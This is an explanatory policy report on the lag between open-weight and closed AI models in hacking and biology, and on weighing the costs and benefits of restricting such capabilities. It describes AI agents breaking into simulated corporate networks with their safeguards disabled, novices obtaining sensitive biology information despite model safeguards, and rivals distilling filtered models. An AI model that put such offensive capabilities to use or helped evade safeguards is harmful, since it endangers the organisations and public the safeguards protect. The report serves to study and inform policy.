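| Doing Life Advanced: the model starts outside, with only a vulnerable website to attack | 1 full attack in 10 attempts | None; the best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: a well-secured network with no planted way in | None in 12 attempts | None in 12 attempts |

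Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent. The networks also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI had deliberately left a route through both versions of Doing Life.

AISI turned off Mythos's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot serves it. This is a fair way to compare the models' abilities, but a criminal would find Mythos much harder to use than its scores suggest.

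AISI did not test exploit writing separately, although it had been Kimi K3's main weakness. Moonshot's own figures suggest a large improvement, from 33.3% for K3 to 81% for K3.1 Pro on the company's test of solving real software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot said the new model was still behind the best closed models.

Closed models had also improved by December. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that the two OpenAI models broke into that network in every completed run. Kimi had caught up with the closed models of June, and AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

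### Why other estimates differ

In October Epoch AI estimated that the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate is based on an index that combines many tests into one score. When Epoch introduced the index in June, it covered about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit writing (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Some were AISI's own tests, so the two organisations' estimates are not fully independent.

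Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open model, with a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

Much of the difference from AISI's estimate probably comes from how each organisation counts. Epoch counted back from October, while AISI counts back from the open model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, about four to five months after those two OpenAI models, but had not yet published the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Under Epoch's method, the lag grows every month until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on the day Mantell and Stewart published their summary.

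*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a human expert. It puts the lag at 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model.

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
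| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacking simulated networks | About 5 months, to publication of the weights |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, mainly exploit writing | 6–7 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

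All of these estimates are well under a year, except the top of AISI's range for 2025. But they all start from a closed model's release, and the developer may already have been using the model internally for a couple of months.

### Why rivals catch up so quickly

A developer that follows the leader can usually reach similar capabilities with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's general index after using about one eleventh as much computing. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if the true figure were half as large, Kimi K2.5 would have used only about a fifth as much.

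Part of the saving comes from better training methods, many of which researchers publish. In 2017, for example, a team at Google described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. During training, it can process all the words in a passage at once, while earlier designs processed them one at a time. Developers could therefore train much larger models on the same number of chips. Once a method like this is public, a government cannot recall it, just as it cannot recall published weights.

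Developers can also improve a model a lot without repeating expensive pretraining. Z.ai said that "every gain" in GLM-5.3 came from post-training the same base model as GLM-5.2 (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise adds much more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3 (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and the developer rewards its successes. Hacking is well suited to this because a computer can check immediately whether an attack worked. Moonshot took about three months to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro. A rule that covered only new pretraining runs would not have applied to either upgrade.

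#### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the most disputed explanation. Moonshot and Z.ai were among six Chinese companies that US security agencies accused in September of using it to copy American models. In November, Reuters cited one unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

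If Chinese developers keep the lag short mainly through distillation, American companies could lengthen it by finding and closing the accounts used to copy their models. If those developers rely mostly on their own research, closing the accounts would gain little time.

Kimi K3 is some evidence that distillation matters. The Decoder suggests that the model could match leading Western models on standard tests without learning to write advanced exploits, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them. A developer that trained on Claude's answers would therefore have had few good examples of such exploits, which would explain why K3 did so badly on the Chrome flaws.

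But K3.1 Pro improved greatly within three months. Moonshot may have taught it to hack through its own reinforcement learning, copied another model with weaker filters, or done both. Nobody outside Moonshot knows which. In any case, Anthropic's filters did not delay Moonshot for long.

#### Chip supply

A shortage of chips should slow Chinese developers. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, China would take a little over two years to reach the current US level.

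If computing power alone determined how good models are, one might therefore expect Chinese models to be about two years behind. They are closer to half a year behind, so more efficient training and copying probably make up much of the difference. This estimate is rough because national totals don't show how much computing power any one company uses for training, and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad and may have obtained others illegally. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

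The American rules on exporting and renting chips could lengthen the lag, but the latest took effect on November 19, too late to affect K3.1 Pro.

### How much time the limits on Mythos 5 gained

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service four and a half months later, on October 23, and promised to release the weights by November 4, which makes the delay about five months. How much of that delay Anthropic caused depends on what it would otherwise have done.

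If Mythos 5's developer had published its weights in June, anyone could have downloaded the model that day, so keeping them private delayed its spread by the full five months. But this worked only because other leading developers also kept their weights private. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 in April without publishing its weights. If it had published them, anyone could have downloaded a model not far behind Mythos 5 since the spring.

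If Anthropic had instead kept the weights private but sold Mythos 5 to everyone, without vetting customers or filtering hacking requests, criminals could have used it immediately. The vetting and filters therefore protected people from misuse of Mythos itself. But Moonshot would still have needed time to build its own model. Companies sell most general abilities to anyone, and Epoch estimates that open models match them after four months on average. So Kimi would probably have taken about four of the five months anyway, and the vetting and filters may have delayed it by about one month.

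That one month is very uncertain. Epoch's estimates of six to seven months for hacking and four months in general would suggest an extra delay of two or three months, although Epoch may have calculated the two slightly differently. CAISI found the opposite pattern with GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier on hacking than in general. A reasonable range for the extra delay is therefore zero to about three months.

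The total is longer if the count starts on April 7, when Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to outside partners. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests. From April 7, nearly seven months passed before the Kimi weights came out.

Even seven months is a short delay for such a large advance. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. If closed models had stayed on that trend, they would have reached its level in November 2026, and open models would have followed in the spring of 2027 at the earliest. Judging by results on AISI's networks, an open model reached that level in November. Anthropic's unexpected jump therefore did not give defenders an unusually long time before an open model caught up.

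Moonshot also voluntarily removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reports that the released model solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so an attacker who wanted the missing skill could have downloaded that model instead.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

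The most direct evidence would be Moonshot's training records, which would show how much of its hacking data came from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish log data on suspicious accounts, including how many hacking requests the accounts made and how many the filters blocked. Neither source would be complete, since a company may not notice every account that copies its model.

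Testers could learn more by comparing the same open model's lag behind closed models on different skills. For example, they could compare its lag on exploit writing, which closed models often refuse to do, with its lag on ordinary debugging, which they rarely refuse. If the lag on exploit writing were consistently longer over several generations, the filters would probably be slowing rivals down. The testers would have to switch off the closed models' safeguards, as AISI did, or they would be measuring refusals as well as ability.

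A capability that a company uses only internally would be another good test, because rivals could not distil it. If they matched it as quickly as they match models on sale, distillation could hardly be the main reason they catch up so fast.

If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model should be able to break into the Zero Energy network in the first half of 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models that year. If the first break-in by an open model came much later, that would be some evidence that tighter restrictions were working, but ruling out chance would take results from several models.

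### Whether the lag is similar in biology

AISI warns against generalizing its results to other capabilities. The lag in biology could be shorter or longer, depending on the skill.

Restrictions may hardly delay the spread of factual knowledge. As the first section described, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's best closed model on bioweapons knowledge in 2025. Models learn facts from text, and much of the relevant text is public. Developers can filter it out of their training data, but some won't. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in its comparison.

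Open models may lag further behind at guiding someone through laboratory work. Developers can't use reinforcement learning nearly as easily to teach this skill, because a biologist may wait days to learn whether a culture has grown, while a computer can test thousands of attempted exploits in an afternoon. Some developers may also have useful laboratory data that rivals would struggle to copy. But a model that reasons better in general will probably also be better at working out why an experiment failed, and open models are only about four months behind in general ability.

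Researchers could measure this lag by giving similar groups of novices either an open model or an older closed one and asking them to carry out the same harmless laboratory task. Such trials would be slow and expensive, and the models would be out of date by the end. Without them, a government that bases its biosecurity plans on the five months between Mythos and Kimi is guessing that the lag is similar in both fields.

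## What harm follows the spread, and whether defenders use the delay

A delay of a few months helps a lot only if the capability would have done serious harm and defenders use the time. People disagree about both. In cybersecurity, the evidence includes laboratory tests, counts of real attacks, and Anthropic's public record of the flaws its models have found. In biology, it is mostly a few trials with novices.

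### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond existing tools. To estimate it, researchers first need a baseline of what the same attacker could do with a search engine, ordinary software and the models already available. The cleanest method is to randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the new model, and compare how far each gets.

Researchers also have to work out which steps of an attack the model makes easier. Suppose a novice must get through four steps, with chances of 90, 10, 50 and 50 percent. The chance of completing all four is 2.25 percent. A model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 2.5 percent, but one that improves the chance of the second step from 10 to 80 percent raises the overall chance to 18 percent. The harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. A model that teaches skilled criminals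 nothing could still add a lot of harm if it lets each of them attack a hundred companies at once.

If every new open model is slightly more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk beyond that of existing models, even though the total risk grows a great deal over a few years. Using the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, as the baseline for every model would show the accumulated change.

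### Hacking tests

RAND, an American research organisation, has measured how quickly the baseline for hacking moved. In its first study, people had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant help, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

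In the second study, the agent did nearly all the work, so the study was not a trial with novices. But an agent can carry out an attack for someone who couldn't follow a chatbot's advice. The models RAND used were already on public sale in April 2026, so a stronger model would have added little risk on targets this easy. Its added risk would come from targets that public models couldn't break into.

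Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, is a target of that kind. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network has no planted way in and follows many recommended practices for defence.

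| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its networks before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

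The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The missing security team may matter most, because a good team would have time to notice a 15-hour intrusion, though many small organisations have nobody watching overnight.

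Comparing the models is more informative than the success rate alone, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The security-testing company Irregular, which evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, also found a large jump on challenges that use real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, still fewer than half, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What attackers have done so far

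If these abilities were already causing widespread harm, records of software flaws should show signs of it. By November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year in the international CVE catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracker CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

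VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. Because the total number of flaws had doubled, the number exploited would also have roughly doubled, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026.

That calculation is rough. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately avoids dividing one count by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the total has grown partly for reasons unrelated to AI or to attacks. Counting exploited flaws directly is safer. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds. Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's because the two count differently, but both indicate a substantial increase.

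The exploited share may also rise later. Zero Day Clock had counted 57,883 published flaws by the end of August. If its count is comparable with VulnCheck's, about 40 percent of the year's flaws came out in the following ten or eleven weeks, and attackers have had little time to exploit them.

Flaws known to have been found with AI look less dangerous than average. About 1 percent of them had been exploited by July, and a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But criminals who find flaws with AI keep quiet about it, whereas people who find flaws in order to report them usually take the credit. The 1 percent figure is therefore good evidence about what happens to defenders' discoveries but poor evidence about how often attackers use AI.

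Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and repaired versions of a program than to discover flaws themselves, since the difference reveals what was wrong. Once a repair is published, attackers can work out the flaw and attack everyone who has not yet installed the repair.

More than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free software that medical practices use for patient records, received CVE numbers in November. VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries, and attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours after the numbers were assigned (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws had appeared in the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, so official lists can miss ongoing attacks. Baines does not show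 that the attackers used AI, and people exploited new flaws quickly before AI could help them.

These records don't show how much harm AI has added. The number of exploited flaws has increased, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many attacks depended on AI, or how many of those used an open model. Counting flaws also doesn't measure harm, since one flaw in a hospital system can do more damage than a hundred in obscure programs.

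### Black October

October 2026 became known as "Black October" after a rush of critical flaws in popular software late in the month. They included PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. Then the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would follow existing trends at a faster pace. As evidence he pointed to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He thought people who had predicted disaster from such models were about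 to be proved wrong.

Lambert (2026) reconsidered this on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He gives more credit to safety researchers who predicted a period of instability, though he still thinks others exaggerated. He also thinks open models help balance attack and defence.

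His original test was weaker than he suggested. On AISI's networks, the first open model to match Mythos 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November. A month is also too short to be sure that a model has done no harm, because investigators may take much longer to discover an intrusion and identify the intruder's tools.

But Black October is also weak evidence against open models. Most of the news was about disclosed flaws, and a successful effort to find and fix flaws would also produce many disclosures. Lambert takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working. He does not treat the Binance incident as good evidence of a new danger, because hackers have stolen cryptocurrency for years.

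Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. He points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. But criminals already trick people into visiting malicious websites every day. The model helped with a much harder step, finding an exploitable flaw in a modern browser.

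### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The case for a delay depends on defenders repairing flaws before attackers can find them. The best public evidence on whether they do comes from the open-source side of Project Glasswing, which gave vetted defenders early access to Mythos. Anthropic also searches open-source code with its own models, reports flaws to each project's maintainers, and records its findings in a public ledger.

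On November 2, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, and 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws they knew about. The numbers come from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who found only 15 more fixes in the ledger than in early September. He calls the results damning in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

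The true share is probably higher. Anthropic (2026) reported on the same day that maintainers had released repairs for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's count includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to the company, while Garrity counted only entries marked "fixed". He adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its review by advertising its products, though this does not make its numbers wrong.

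Anthropic's figures also show how the repairs have progressed since May, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted an earlier version.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers therefore repaired about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. The share repaired doubled, but the backlog tripled.

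These numbers are a poor measure of how quickly a typical maintainer works. The ledger more than doubled between September and November, so many of the reports were probably only weeks old. Some reported flaws may not need a quick repair, or any repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or published, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six as minor. Without comparable figures from before AI, it is also hard to tell whether maintainers have become slower or just have more to do.

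The ledger also leaves out commercial software, so Microsoft may find and repair a flaw in Windows without Anthropic recording it. Some Glasswing partners who were surveyed had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but these have not necessarily been repaired. Anthropic has also said that it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Large companies with security staff have probably used the delay much better than volunteers have, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wants its programme to look successful.

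The ledger overstates repairs because it lists a flaw as repaired once the maintainer publishes a new version, but users remain exposed until they install it. A water company or hospital may take months to install it, while attackers may need only a day to exploit the flaw, as the attacks on OpenEMR show.

Most of the delay in fixing a flaw happens before its maintainer hears about it. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed about 94 percent of those, including some that had already been reported and some that maintainers do not plan to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that the bottleneck is human capacity. Delaying the spread of these capabilities for longer would give the people who check and repair flaws more time, but hiring more of them would also help.

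AI can write some of the repairs, but people still need to check them. The Hacker News cites research by the security company Veracode in which about 44 percent of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk. Maintainers also have to decide what to repair first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams consider each flaw's theoretical severity along with whether attackers are using it, which of their systems are exposed, and how much damage a break-in would do.

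Reported flaws are becoming harder to keep secret. Garrity found that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different models are increasingly finding the same flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details, and 45 days for other flaws. It will agree on separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changing a shared technical standard.

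The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers would find the flaws within a few months anyway. But they also put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind. Some serious flaws that Anthropic reported more than 90 days ago are still not public, and Anthropic has given their maintainers another 30 days.

### How much models help novices in biology

Biology has no comparable record of attacks because no major AI-assisted attack has happened yet. The Belfer Center's pre-mortem ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios for how one might occur. Researchers have to learn what models add by running trials in which people with no laboratory training attempt harmless tasks.

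The results depend heavily on whether participants work on a computer or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked through eight sets of written or computer-based biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. About 90 percent of the novices with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

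The effect was much smaller in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completing the whole process.

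The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success.

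Together, the two studies suggest that models had made information much easier to find and understand, but had done much less to make the lab work easier. Practical knowledge that people gain at the bench probably explains part of the gap. For example, a novice may not notice that a culture looks wrong, and so may never ask the model about it.

The laboratory trial is now out of date as a measure of current models. Such results can change quickly. In RAND's two hacking studies, chatbots gave little help in August 2025, but agents solved every challenge the following April. Results in biology may change more slowly, because an agent can type commands into a computer but can't handle a test tube for a novice. Better models could still help by analysing photographs of failed experiments or by watching through a camera and giving instructions, and automated laboratories could do some of the handling.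 A new trial with current models would be far more useful than further debate about the old one.

Someone trying to make a weapon would also face obstacles that the participants did not. The researchers gave the participants a laboratory and materials. An attacker would have to get these without attracting attention, produce enough of the pathogen, keep it infectious, and release it effectively, probably without being able to test the result. A model might help plan each step, but suppliers and police can still interrupt the physical work.

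### Why a pathogen can't be patched

Once a maintainer repairs a flaw in a program, anyone can copy the repair with almost no effort. Installing it may be slow and sometimes breaks other things, but it permanently removes that flaw from the machine. Defenders can also look for flaws before anyone attacks, and a model that is better at finding flaws can make the software safer.

The human body has no equivalent of a software repair. Working out how a new virus could infect people does not make anyone less vulnerable to it. A vaccine takes much longer to reach everyone than a software repair does, and the virus may evolve to escape it. In the meantime, infected people pass the virus to others, including people the attacker never meant to harm. Malicious software can also spread by itself, but its victims can disconnect their machines and restore them from backups.

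In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months can give defenders enough time to fix many of the flaws that a new model would find, provided that people install the patches. In biology, knowing the danger earlier achieves little unless governments use the time to build the broad defences that Toner recommends.

It also changes how much governments can learn from experience. They can watch the number of exploited flaws, tighten restrictions if it rises sharply, and still repair much of the damage. A long period without a biological attack would be much less reassuring, because the first successful one could kill a great many people before governments could change the policy.

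## How the costs and benefits of the options are weighed

Deciding whether to restrict an AI capability requires comparing the harm the restriction would prevent with the useful work it would stop. Preventing an engineered pandemic could justify blocking a lot of ordinary biology, but a few scam emails are not reason enough to block much ordinary writing. Most real decisions are less clear. In the 2023 paper that named the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, Anderljung and Hazell proposed a formula for this comparison, but frontier companies mostly use capability thresholds instead.

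### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell use the name "Misuse Chain" for their three stages, which run from getting a capability to the response after the harm. A policy can act at any stage. Against fake sexual images of real people, for example, a developer can stop its image model from producing them, a social media company can find and remove them, and the police can prosecute whoever made them.

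Some of the necessary capabilities do not come from AI. Export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, mostly restrict chemicals, not information about how toxic they are.

Governments can also respond to misuse by changing their rules. In 2019 a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them that GPT-2 had written them. The federal government's website for public comments now checks that a human is submitting them.

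Policies at the later stages block less legitimate use, mainly because the people applying them know more about what is happening. The owner of a network, for example, can see whether someone is breaking in. Policies at the first stage can stop whole kinds of work. Anderljung and Hazell's example is a ban on any text about violence, which would also stop people from using a model to analyse novels that mention violence.

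Some measures at the first stage hardly affect honest users, because they only make later measures work better. For example, if a developer keeps a record of what its model produces, the police may be able to trace a harmful output to the person who requested it. The developer doesn't have to refuse anyone, though its users give up some privacy.

### The two ratios

The formula has two parts. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

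**Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)**

The costs and benefits of each option should both include effects on people who are not directly involved. Academics who study a model's flaws help everyone who relies on it, so blocking their research costs more than the academics themselves lose. Preventing misuse can also help people who were never targets. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did nothing to stop it, which would make email less useful for everyone.

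The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more a restriction affects misuse than legitimate use:

**Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)**

Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If the result is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than the value lost.

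The paper's verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio divides the percentage fall in the value of use by the percentage fall in harm. This is inverted, since it would give an imprecise restriction a higher score than a precise one. The paper's formula fits the rest of the argument, so it is the version to use.

Anderljung and Hazell mention a tool that performed poorly, OpenAI's 2023 classifier for detecting AI-written text, which might have helped to identify automated phishing. It caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing, so it was only about 2.9 times as likely to flag AI-written text as human writing.

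The ratios also help explain Anderljung and Hazell's three conditions for restricting a capability. Severe harm raises the Value Ratio, and a narrow restriction raises the Targetedness Ratio. A restriction prevents more misuse when defences at the later stages are weak. If a bank's security would have stopped a fraud anyway, blocking the model used to plan it achieves little.

Governments restrict access to nuclear weapons partly because the defences against someone who already has them are so poor. Missile defence is difficult and may make a confrontation more likely, and nobody wants to depend on the threat of retaliation. For an app such as DeepNude, which alters photos to make people appear nude, the harm outweighs the benefit so clearly that society would lose little from even a complete ban.

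Drug-discovery models are a harder case because they do a lot of good. Anderljung and Hazell argue that the possible harm is still large enough to justify spending heavily on a narrow restriction. A developer could offer such a model only online, block very toxic compounds, and approve exceptions for researchers working on countermeasures.

A restriction doesn't have to meet all three conditions, but the case for it is stronger when it meets more of them. Restrictions on help with bioweapons come closer to meeting all three than restrictions on help with hacking do.

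### A worked example

Suppose people use a model 1,000,000 times a year for legitimate work worth $10 each time. They also misuse it 20 times a year, at a cost to society of $1 million each time. (These numbers are invented.) The legitimate uses are worth $10 million and the misuses cost $20 million, so the Value Ratio, which is the cost of misuse divided by the value of legitimate use, is 2.

The developer adds a filter that blocks 80 percent of the misuses and 1 percent of the legitimate uses. The blocked misuses would have caused $16 million in harm, but half of that harm happens anyway because some attackers switch to other tools, so the filter prevents $8 million. The 10,000 legitimate uses it blocks are worth $0.1 million, so it prevents 80 times as much harm as it costs. The formula gives the same answer, since the Targetedness Ratio is (80 ÷ 1) × (0.5 ÷ 1), or 40, and multiplying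 it by the Value Ratio of 2 gives 80.

This is an excellent result, even though the filter blocks 625 legitimate uses for every misuse it catches. When misuse is rare but very harmful, a filter can be good even if nearly all the uses it blocks are legitimate.

If the developer withdraws the model instead, all use and misuse of it stops. As before, half the harm still happens through other tools, so withdrawal prevents $10 million of harm and costs $10 million in lost use. The ratio of benefit to cost is 1, so society is no better off.

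The choice changes if each misuse costs $100 million.

| Cost of each misuse | Measure | Harm prevented | Use lost | Ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | Filter | $8m | $0.1m | 80 | $7.9m |
| $1m | Withdrawal | $10m | $10m | 1 | $0 |
| $100m | Filter | $800m | $0.1m | 8,000 | $799.9m |
| $100m | Withdrawal | $1,000m | $10m | 100 | $990m |

When each misuse costs $100 million, the filter has a much better ratio of benefits to costs, but withdrawal has the larger net benefit because it also stops the misuses that get past the filter. Moving from the filter to withdrawal prevents another $200 million of harm and costs another $9.9 million, so a developer that chose the option with the best ratio would leave society about $190 million worse off. The developer should instead compare the added benefit of going further with the added cost. When each misuse costs $1 million, the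 same move prevents only another $2 million of harm, which is less than it costs. The two options have the same net benefit when each misuse costs $4.95 million.

A better filter can also change the answer. If it caught 99 percent of misuses and still blocked only 1 percent of uses, it would be almost exactly as good as withdrawal, even at $100 million per misuse. Research on better safeguards can therefore be very valuable.

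The formula leaves out the cost of the filter. If this filter cost $1 million a year to build and run, its ratio in the $1 million case would fall from 80 to about 7. These costs can be large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system needs extra computing equal to about 20 percent of the computing used for the inference it monitors.

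### When an open-weight substitute arrives

The example accounts for marginal risk by assuming that half the harm from caught misuses happens anyway. This share will rise as other developers catch up. The next table varies the share while keeping the cost of each misuse at $100 million.

| Share of caught harm that happens anyway | Net benefit of the filter | Net benefit of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
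| 50% | $799.9m | $990m |
| 90% | $159.9m | $190m |
| 99% | $15.9m | $10m |
| 100% | –$0.1m | –$10m |

An equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would bring the share close to 100 percent. Attackers would then lose almost nothing by switching to it, and both measures would do more harm than good. Withdrawal would stop being the better option at a slightly lower share, about 97.5 percent.

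The table assumes that honest users cannot switch to the open model. If it suited them just as well, society would lose almost nothing from the restriction, which would mainly send the developer's customers to a less careful competitor. But some honest users would find switching harder than a criminal would. A hospital may need months to approve a new model, or may have rules against using it at all.

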